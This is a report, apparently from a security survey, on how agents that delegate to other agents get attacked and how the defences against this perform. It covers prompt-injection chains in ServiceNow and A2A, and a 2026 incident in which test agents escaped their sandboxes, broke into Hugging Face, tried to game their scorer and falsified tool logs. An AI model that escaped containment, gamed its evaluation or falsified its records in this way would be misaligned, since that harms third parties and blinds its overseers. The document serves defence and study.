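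Several default settings made the demonstration possible. Agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined one team and became discoverable, which let the orchestrator offer them work. The default language models also supported discovery. When an agent couldn't finish a task, the orchestrator looked for a teammate that could help. By default, all the agents ran with the privileges of whoever had started the conversation.

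Costello created a user who could submit support tickets but couldn't read other people's, and planted instructions in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then used an agent that read and categorized tickets. That agent lacked the tools to follow the planted instructions, so the system brought in a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-ranking user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

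The categorizing agent looked safe when judged by source-action pairs, because it could do little besides read. But discovery let text that reached this agent trigger the more powerful agent's actions, so separating the two no longer helped. Because those actions ran with the administrator's privileges, they could do more damage than the ticket's author could alone.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behavior was intended, and it clarified its documentation. That left the fix to customers, who can require human approval for powerful tools and put agents with different jobs on separate teams. AppOmni benefits from publicizing the problem because it sells a product that monitors Now Assist agents, but ServiceNow's reply supports AppOmni's description of how the agents behave.

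Costello also found a more severe ServiceNow flaw that is easy to confuse with this one. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* describes a way for someone who hasn't logged in to impersonate another user. According to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and nobody had seen it exploited by the time ServiceNow announced the patch. The flaw was in how the platform identified people and didn't depend on one agent trusting another.

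### Remote agents under someone else's control

On October 31, 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The attack targets agents connected by A2A, which can keep a conversation open across several messages. A remote agent may legitimately ask for clarification before it answers, but a malicious one can use the same opportunity to make requests unrelated to the task.

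Unit 42 built a financial assistant and a malicious research agent as a test. When a user asked the assistant for market news, it passed the request to the research agent. In one trial, the research agent replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, and the assistant disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In another, the research agent's messages led the assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary at the end.

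A2A had no flaw to patch, because the protocol had delivered the messages as designed. Unit 42 recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, and that software check whether a conversation has strayed from the original request. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrated a related problem that begins earlier, when an orchestrator reads a remote agent's Agent Card and follows instructions hidden in it.

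Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling used in a real attack. It considers the risk lower when a single administrator controls all the agents, as is usual for subagents in a coding harness. The risk increases if a company's orchestrator delegates programming work to another company's agents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness that it must use to obtain a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access.

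The two main accounts, both published in August, are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, researchers from Redwood Research and the evaluation organization METR examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

The sandboxes were separate, but many shared one copy of Artifactory, a service from which agents installed software packages. Any agent that could install packages could also create folders there, and other agents could see the folders' names. On July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and put a request for help in a folder name. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using folder names as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

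Impossible tasks were a large part of the reason. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join.

Agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them for other agents to use. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the production machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

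Most of the agents aimed to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to calculate the correct flag for any task. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also read their records and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. The agent that started the board presented the check as fact when it handed its work to a successor, which then organized much of the effort to get around the check. The mistaken report helped direct the work of hundreds of agents, although nobody had meant to deceive them.

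### How agents came to follow one another's orders

The successor had the same task and a much larger budget. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work again. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. This was a delegation chain in practice, although no person had put the successor in charge of the other agents.

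METR suggests that agents may have treated such assignments as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this training also led them to cooperate through channels it never intended. The investigators didn't test that explanation, so the incident doesn't establish why agents comply with their peers, a question the laboratory experiments also left open.

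Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, even though agents recognized that the activity was outside their assigned tasks. The version of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, describes one agent that judged another's activity on Hugging Face to be malicious and took no part.

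Agents could not reliably tell who had written a message on the board. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. METR also found an agent that acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

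Approval rules were no more reliable. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and treated their silence as consent.

Some agents also learned to falsify records of their actions to show one command when a different one had run. METR found false tool results in at least 96 records, about 7% of those it examined. All appeared to be small tests, though more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. An orchestrator that checks a subagent's report against a log gains little if the subagent can alter the log.

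### What the break-in shows about isolation

OpenAI had several warnings that its agents weren't isolated. In May, agents were leaving one another notes in Artifactory, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. On June 27, security staff investigated an alert and found agents using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an outage, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access.

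OpenAI replaced the service, removed the shared credentials from new research work and blocked the route to administrator access that it knew about, but agents could still write where other agents could read. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents built the new board the next day. According to OpenAI, the managers responsible for incident response didn't yet appreciate the importance of the agents' communication.

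OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident two days later. It then removed Artifactory from the affected environment, strengthened the sandboxes, restricted network access and expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

In this incident, OpenAI's own agents wrote the messages on the board while pursuing tasks that OpenAI had set, unlike prompt injection by an outsider, where an attacker plants the text. A filter on text from outside would therefore have missed these messages. An outsider who gained access to the board could probably have issued assignments too, since agents could post under any name.

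The incident shows that separate sandboxes don't isolate agents that can all write to the same service. Agents can pass messages through a package store, issue tracker or shared cache even if nobody designed it for communication, and each agent's permission to use it can look harmless on its own.

The incident is much weaker evidence of how likely similar behavior is in ordinary coding work. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the tests left out many of the company's usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running agents with the Codex harness and its system prompt could cut the rate at which they compromised outside infrastructure to below 1% of its original level. Nobody outside the company has reported repeating those experiments.

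### What case reports can establish

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Calculating a rate requires both the number of failures and the number of systems in which they could have occurred, and neither is known. If 100 companies had suffered an attack through a subagent, for example, the rate would be 10% among 1,000 companies that used subagents and 0.1% among 100,000.

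The known cases are also a selective sample. Lisichkin could study Google's agents because their code and comments were public, but most companies' internal automation is private. Pillar Security, AppOmni and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they have a reason to find and publicize such problems. Vendors of the affected products have reasons to play the problems down, and their judgments affect what gets counted. A tally of urgent security patches would miss two of these cases, because ServiceNow called the behavior intended and Microsoft saw no urgent need for a fix.

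Lists of incidents can also make the problem look larger than it is. The OECD incident database entry *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, treats Lisichkin's findings as a breach of obligations to protect intellectual property, although they came from a researcher's demonstration. A timeline in kenhuangus's *Coding Agent Security* includes a 2025 test in which planted text led the coding agent Devin to run malware, and a 2026 compromise of software packages belonging to an agent framework. Neither entry is evidence of misplaced trust between agents, because the Devin test involved one agent and a tampered package can harm its users whether or not their agents delegate.

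The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented of these cases, but even its public record has gaps. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text. When the reports came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

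The investigators also had to trust AI agents, because they had six days and far too much material to read. They gave most of the analysis to agents, which often managed their own subagents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators checked what they could, but expect that some errors remain.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such logs could provide a count of failures, but companies would also have to publish how often their agents delegate before anyone could estimate a failure rate for delegation.

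The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents directing one another can cause real damage, but no outsider was behind it. Attacks by outsiders through a delegation chain have worked in demonstrations, none of which had a known victim. Such attacks may still be rare in practice, or victims may have noticed a stolen credential or an altered file without tracing it to a message between two agents.

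## Trials of defences: separate permissions, external checks and isolation

Developers can protect a delegation chain by making its models better at recognising planted instructions. They can also limit what each agent can do, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually mislead one of them. Researchers disagree about how much each approach can achieve, and many designs use both.

### Better judgment or tighter limits

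The first approach treats prompt injection as an error of judgment that training can correct. Model providers train and prompt their models to be sceptical of instructions from untrusted sources, and OpenAI's Chain of Command is part of this. Some products add a classifier, a second model that checks for planted instructions before the agent reads them. A model that recognises an attack can refuse it even when its permissions allow the harmful action, and nobody has to predict which permissions each task will need.

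Newer models resist crude attacks well, but Wang and Mannby found that when agents delegate, the group's error rate is that of its weakest agent. A company that buys a better model for its orchestrator therefore gains little if the orchestrator still delegates the reading to a cheaper model.

The second approach starts from permissions. Muruaga argues that the damage from an injection depends on how the system grants authority, so designers should expect an attacker to take over some component. Muruaga doesn't dismiss better models, however. Dantuluri and Sundi build on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that agents may always be open to injection, and accept filters only as an addition to external limits, because a filter just makes a successful attack less likely.

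Many designs combine the two approaches because they fail in different cases. A model that reads an edit to the refund file might be able to tell whether it is correct or harmful, which a permission check can't do. But the model can miss a well-disguised instruction, so the permission check is still useful because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. Permission checks can also be much faster. A full check by the filtering model in LLM Shield, a product sold by Dantuluri and Sundi's company, takes about 190 milliseconds, while their separate prototype checks a permission in about 2.6 millionths of a second.

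### CapScope: permissions fixed before the agents read anything

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which gives each subagent its own permissions and checks them outside the model. CapScope is an extension to Pi, one of the harnesses in the TrustFork tests.

CapScope uses a separate model call to predict which files and commands a job will need. The model sees only the developer's request and the names of the project's files and folders. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling, a list of permissions that no agent can exceed for the rest of the session. For the refund fix, the ceiling might allow agents to read the whole project, edit the source folder and run the tests. Text inside the files can't widen the ceiling, because the ceiling is set before any model reads them.

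The orchestrator then delegates as usual, but each request to launch a subagent includes proposed permissions for it. Code outside the model compares the proposal with the ceiling and drops whatever the ceiling doesn't cover. If D is the ceiling and C′ the set of proposed permissions, the subagent receives

C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D},

where c′ ⪯ c means that c′ allows the same kind of action as c, on no wider a range of files or commands. The reader would receive permission only to read, the runner to read and run the tests, and the patcher to read the project and edit the refund file.

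Unlike strict attenuation, this allows an orchestrator that cannot edit anything to grant the patcher permission to edit, because the ceiling, not the orchestrator's own tools, limits what it can grant. A designer can therefore withhold editing tools from an orchestrator that reads outside text.

The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. It works out a file's true location before checking access, so a path that uses links or parent folders can't lead to a file outside the permitted area. It checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run the tests doesn't extend to another command attached to the test command.

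Suppose the output of the refund test contains a planted instruction for the runner to replace the payment program's signing key, which is stored in an ordinary source file. CapScope blocks the edit because the runner has no permission to write. A list of forbidden files and commands probably wouldn't, because the file's name doesn't look dangerous. A single set of permissions for the whole task wouldn't either, because the repair requires edits to the source folder.

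The runner can still mention the note in its report. If the orchestrator turned the note into a task for the patcher, and the patcher's permissions covered the whole source folder, the edit would succeed. Limiting the patcher to the refund file would prevent that too.

### What happened in 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. An orchestrator delegated to a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests. The researchers planted an instruction in the project's README, its AGENTS.md file of standing instructions, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a source comment or the test output. The instruction asked for something plausible but unnecessary, such as running one of the project's utilities. An agent that complied left a harmless marker.

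They ran each combination three times under four permission systems, all with the model Qwen3.5-Flash, which makes 75 runs per system.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One general list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One set of permissions tailored to the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
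| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The general list made almost no difference, because the injected actions were ordinary work inside the project. Tailoring permissions to the task helped, but every agent still had all the permissions the repair required. The drop from 33 to 3 came when each agent received only its own part of those permissions.

Under CapScope, agents still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked all except three of these attempts. The three successful attacks all began in AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute such successes to grants wider than the subtask needed, or to planted text that influenced which task and permissions the orchestrator chose. CapScope limits that influence to what the ceiling allows, but it can't undo a grant that its rules accept.

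CapScope's seven failed repairs had three causes. In two runs, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source, so the patcher couldn't make the repair. In two more, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the job never reached the patcher. In the other three, the tests passed only after the session had run out of time.

The average time more than doubled compared with ambient authority, partly because agents kept trying after a refusal. In 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack, the agent tried it more than once. The trial had no human approval, and a developer who saw the first refusal could have stopped further attempts. In the Claude Code source snapshot that Barbaste and colleagues studied, the harness counts refused requests and goes back to asking the user after a set number.

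### What CapScope leaves open

CapScope doesn't make permitted actions safe. A patcher allowed to edit the refund file can still add a harmful rounding rule to it. The trial provides little evidence about this danger, since none of the repairs needed the injected actions. An attacker who knew how CapScope worked would ask for something the patcher was allowed to do.

It also does not keep data confidential, because an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and copy it into a permitted file in the next. The limits on reading apply only to the dedicated file-reading tool, so an agent can still use shell search commands to look outside its permitted folders.

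An allowed command can also run code that nobody has approved. When the runner starts the tests, the test program loads the project's files, including any that an outside contributor has changed. CapScope checks the command but not what the loaded code does, so Bouras and colleagues recommend running such commands in a sandbox as well.

The results come from one model and five short repairs. The initial prediction would have far more chances to be wrong in a long migration or a change across many files. The trials also did not test attacks through file names. The model that sets the ceiling reads these names, so an attacker could put an instruction in one.

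### The authorization broker

CapScope controls tools inside one harness. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker applies a similar idea to credentials, which agents also use with services outside it. The broker, a program of about 160 lines, sits between agents and tools. It issues the kind of narrowing, recipient-bound tokens described earlier and checks them at every tool call. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

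The simulation mentioned earlier tested 2,000 random delegation scenarios in an artificial environment. The broker cut the number of actions a compromised subagent could take from 8,100 to an average of 1.5.

The first number is the size of the environment and the second is the average number of actions the scenarios assigned to a subagent, so both follow largely from the set-up. If the environment had offered ten times as many actions, the same broker would have appeared to reduce the danger ten times as much. Dantuluri and Sundi recognise this and put more weight on the finding that a captured agent's reach depends on its task and no longer grows with the system.

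The trial therefore shows that the broker enforces a grant as written. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. But no language model took part, so the trial didn't test whether agents could finish useful work with such narrow grants. It also didn't test choosing the grant, which CapScope sometimes got wrong, because the broker's scenarios supplied the right one in advance.

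The commercial interest mentioned earlier also applies here, although LLM Shield is a separate product that this trial didn't test. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't released the broker's code, which makes the trial harder for others to repeat.

### Checking what a program does to the computer

An approved command can run hostile code. One defence is to check the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts these requests before the operating system carries them out. A fixed list of 60 rules decides most of them, for example by allowing programs to read shared software libraries. Network requests pass through a proxy that can inspect the web address and the data the program is sending.

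AgentBouncer sends any request not covered by a rule or an earlier decision to a separate language model, the arbiter, which assesses whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The arbiter refuses anything unsafe, and it requires more certainty about safety when a request seems less necessary. In the trial, it decided only about 8 of some 28,000 requests per task. Without the rules and stored decisions, it would have had to decide nearly all of them, which would have cost about $13 per task instead of less than a cent.

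One attack in the trial used a tool that checked whether a patch was well formed and also silently deleted a system file. The tool call looked harmless to anything that examined only the agent's messages. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, so the agent still finished its task.

Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 harmful goals with four delivery methods: malicious tools, instructions in the task description, scripts already on the machine and altered repositories. The agent worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.6 Luna served as both its model and the arbiter. The table includes several competing defences.

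| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Fixed rules for tool calls (AgentSpec) | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| A classifier for each tool call (LlamaGuard-Tool) | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Comparison with a plan that can change (Drift) | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| Stopping a program after a harmful event (AgentSentinel) | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
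| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | 0.0% | 8.2% |

The classifier stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel interfered much less but often acted too late. In 24 cases, it stopped the program only after the full damage was done. The comparison may favour AgentBouncer somewhat, because Joos and Pradel had to adapt two of the other defences to an agent that can run any shell command.

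AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to an average task. It refused some legitimate requests, but programs usually recovered, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result.

Most of the 36 successful attacks involved steps that didn't look harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Others wrote malicious code to a startup file. The arbiter couldn't judge these writes reliably because it received the file's name but not the new contents.

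Joos and Pradel tested a single agent, so they didn't examine how delegation affects the arbiter, which decides what is necessary by looking at the user's task. In a delegation chain, the harness could show the arbiter either the developer's original request or the orchestrator's message to the subagent. If it used the message, any planted text in that message would influence the arbiter as well.

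### Fixing the order of work

Permissions limit what an agent may do, but a misled orchestrator can still call permitted agents for the wrong reason. Fixed control flow addresses this by setting the possible steps before the system reads untrusted material. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the goal control-flow integrity, which they define as keeping a system to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

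CaMeL, a design for single agents, does this with a planning model that sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no outside data. The model writes a program that contains every step the agent may take. Outside data can decide which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. In the refund fix, a failing test could send the work back to the patcher if the plan included that loop, but a false error message couldn't add a step that runs a contributor's file.

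Such a plan doesn't protect the data that moves through it. If a permitted step sends a message, planted text might still change the message's contents or recipient. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat these as data-flow attacks, which need separate rules.

ControlValve extends the idea to calls between agents. As *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains, a model first draws a graph of permitted calls and writes a rule for each connection in ordinary language. During the task, a program checks each call against the graph, and a second model judges whether the call follows the rule for that connection.

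The rules matter because the graph alone may allow too much. The orchestrator has to call the runner to execute the refund test, so a graph that permits this call will also permit it when prompted by a false report. Only a rule such as "run the existing tests and nothing else" would separate the two cases. If the first model writes a looser rule, a false report can still prompt a permitted call at any point in the task.

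It is uncertain how well fixed plans suit programming. Bouras and colleagues point out that CaMeL's tests used web and email agents, and Joos and Pradel argue that a coding agent has to change its plan when a test fails. A fixed plan can include loops and branches to handle some failures, but it can't cover every cause of a bug.

### Permissions that depend on an agent's record

The defences so far set permissions according to the task. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes also adjusting them to how reliable an agent has been. Its controller keeps five trust scores, covering the accuracy of what the agent reports and the agent's behaviour, role, accountability and compliance with governance rules. A fall in the accuracy score lowers the other four. The agent keeps a permission only while its overall score and any individual scores required for that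 permission stay high enough.

Each score falls faster than it rises. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks, and a failure counts ω times as much as a success, its score settles at

T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, while one that passes 30% falls to about 0.13. The paper proves that, in its model, an agent can't keep a risky permission by being agreeable while its reports become unreliable.

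The trial was a numerical simulation of one agent, with random numbers in place of check results and no language model. When the agent's accuracy dropped from about 0.9 to 0.3, the controller withdrew the permission after an average of 3.1 steps.

That speed may come partly from a sensitive threshold. Under the paper's update rule, three steps lower the accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, but that drop pushed the overall score below its cutoff of 0.55. The overall score must therefore have been only about 0.6 before the change, so an honest agent could also lose its permissions after a few chance failures. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often this would happen.

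The scheme also depends on useful checks existing, which is doubtful for reports that an orchestrator can't easily verify. Three steps may be too many, because in TrustFork harm nearly always remained once a dangerous action was complete.

### Agent Baseline's recommended architecture

Agent Baseline's *The Secure Software Factory* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a recommended architecture for companies whose agents turn requests into tested code. Version 1 appeared on October 13, 2026, and is open for comment. It sets four boundaries that don't depend on the agent's cooperation:

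- **Sandbox:** where the agent's code runs.
- **Network:** which systems it can reach, with everything else blocked by default.
- **Supply chain:** which software packages and other components it can use.
- **Identity and access:** whom the agent acts for and what it may do.

The agent holds no credentials. A proxy at the edge of the sandbox attaches them to permitted requests. If an agent with permission to read the last hour of one service's logs requests another's, the proxy blocks the request until a separate authorization service approves it.

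The architecture has three levels of autonomy, depending on whether a developer, a predefined workflow or an agent chooses the next step. At the highest level, an orchestrator agent divides the work into tasks and proposes permissions for each, but a service outside the orchestrator decides which to grant. Each task then gets its own agent, identity and sandbox. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents communicated through a shared package service, which is a reason to treat the supply chain as a boundary too.

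These are recommendations, and the architecture comes with no trial of how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it delays. Aleyner (2026), in *From baseline to Secure Software Factory*, says that people from Keycard, Socket, Docker, Tessl, Tracebit, Browserbase and Tailscale wrote the architecture. Their agreement is useful evidence of what practitioners consider sensible, but several of these companies sell products for securing or running agents. Aleyner works for Docker, and the article promotes Docker's sandboxes as a way to meet part of the standard.

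Few companies may be ready to use the highest level. Snyk, which helped publish the original Agent Baseline in July, says in *agent baseline 35 controls where should you start* that very few organizations run software factories today. The July draft also calls for companies to test an agent in the configuration and environment where it will operate, according to Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption*. If companies published the results, such tests could eventually provide the missing measurements.

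### What each defence removes, costs and blocks

The success rates of these defences aren't comparable, because the trials used different attacks, models and tasks. The table instead compares what a workflow no longer has to trust under each defence.

| Defence | What it no longer takes on trust | Cost | Legitimate work blocked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and filters | That text an agent reads is safe to obey | About 190 ms for one product's full filter check | Varies; one classifier blocked nearly all work | Tests with many models |
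| CapScope | That a subagent will use only the tools its part needs | Average time rose from 145 to 316 seconds | Four fewer repairs in 75 than with ambient authority | 300 runs with subagents |
| Authorization broker | That whoever holds a credential may use it for anything | Microseconds per check, plus running the service | Not measured | Synthetic simulation |
| AgentBouncer | That an approved command does only what it appears to do | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task | No overall loss of solved tasks | 340 attacks on a single agent |
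| Fixed control flow | That a report is a good reason to add a step | Planning before the task, and sometimes a second model | Steps outside the plan | CaMeL tested on web and email agents |
| Trust-gated permissions | That an agent with a good record is still reliable | Little computing, but regular checks of the agent | Not measured | Proofs and a numerical simulation |
| Agent Baseline | That an orchestrator's plan justifies its permissions | Not measured | Not measured | Recommendation |

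CapScope and AgentBouncer have the strongest evidence for coding agents. CapScope would stop the runner from editing the signing key, but it would not stop hostile code inside the tests. AgentBouncer might stop that code from sending the key to an outsider. Neither team tested the two together.

None of these defences establishes that a subagent's report is true. Trust-gated permissions come closest, but they change only after a check has exposed false reports. The defences tested in TrustFork did little to reduce the final harm from bad advice. A developer still needs independent evidence, such as the test suite Sumner used for the Bun port.

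### Do fixed permissions defeat the purpose of an orchestrator?

An orchestrator is useful largely because it can change its plan. If the refund error turns out to come from a shared currency library, the patcher needs to edit a file nobody expected. Joos and Pradel argue that because the work varies so much, permissions set in advance will be too tight for some tasks and too loose for others. In their own trial, the rules were too tight. Without the arbiter, AgentBouncer stopped every attack, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks. This is an extreme case, because the fixed rules were the same for every task and didn't allow the agent to write to the repository.

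Defenders of task-specific permissions reply that only the outer limit has to be fixed. Under CapScope, the orchestrator can still launch new subagents and divide the work differently, as long as it stays within that limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise accepts that fixed roles aren't enough when a parent agent chooses tasks as it goes, and proposes checking each requested permission against the needs of the task. If a task unexpectedly needs more, as with the currency library, CapScope can prompt the developer to approve one more permission. Progent, an earlier system that Bouras and colleagues compare with theirs, lets permissions narrow automatically but requires approval to widen them.

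The evidence favors this reply for small repairs. Even with human approval switched off, CapScope failed only two of 75 repairs because the ceiling was too narrow. Larger jobs are harder to restrict this way. A ceiling for the whole Bun port would have covered 1,448 files and ruled out very little. Separate permissions could still have helped, because each writer needed only its own file, and the harness could have enforced Sumner's ban on commands that discarded other agents' work.

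Flexibility also creates a new target, because an attacker can try to influence whoever widens the permissions. A developer who receives requests from dozens of agents may start approving them without reading closely. Letting a model decide instead avoids the interruptions but exposes the decision to planted text. AgentBouncer's arbiter never receives tool output, yet attacks that had placed an instruction in the user's task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks. Agent Baseline's architecture requires separate approval for high-impact actions, either automatic or by a person. If the developer gives that approval, they could let the agents edit the currency library without asking and still decide on every release.
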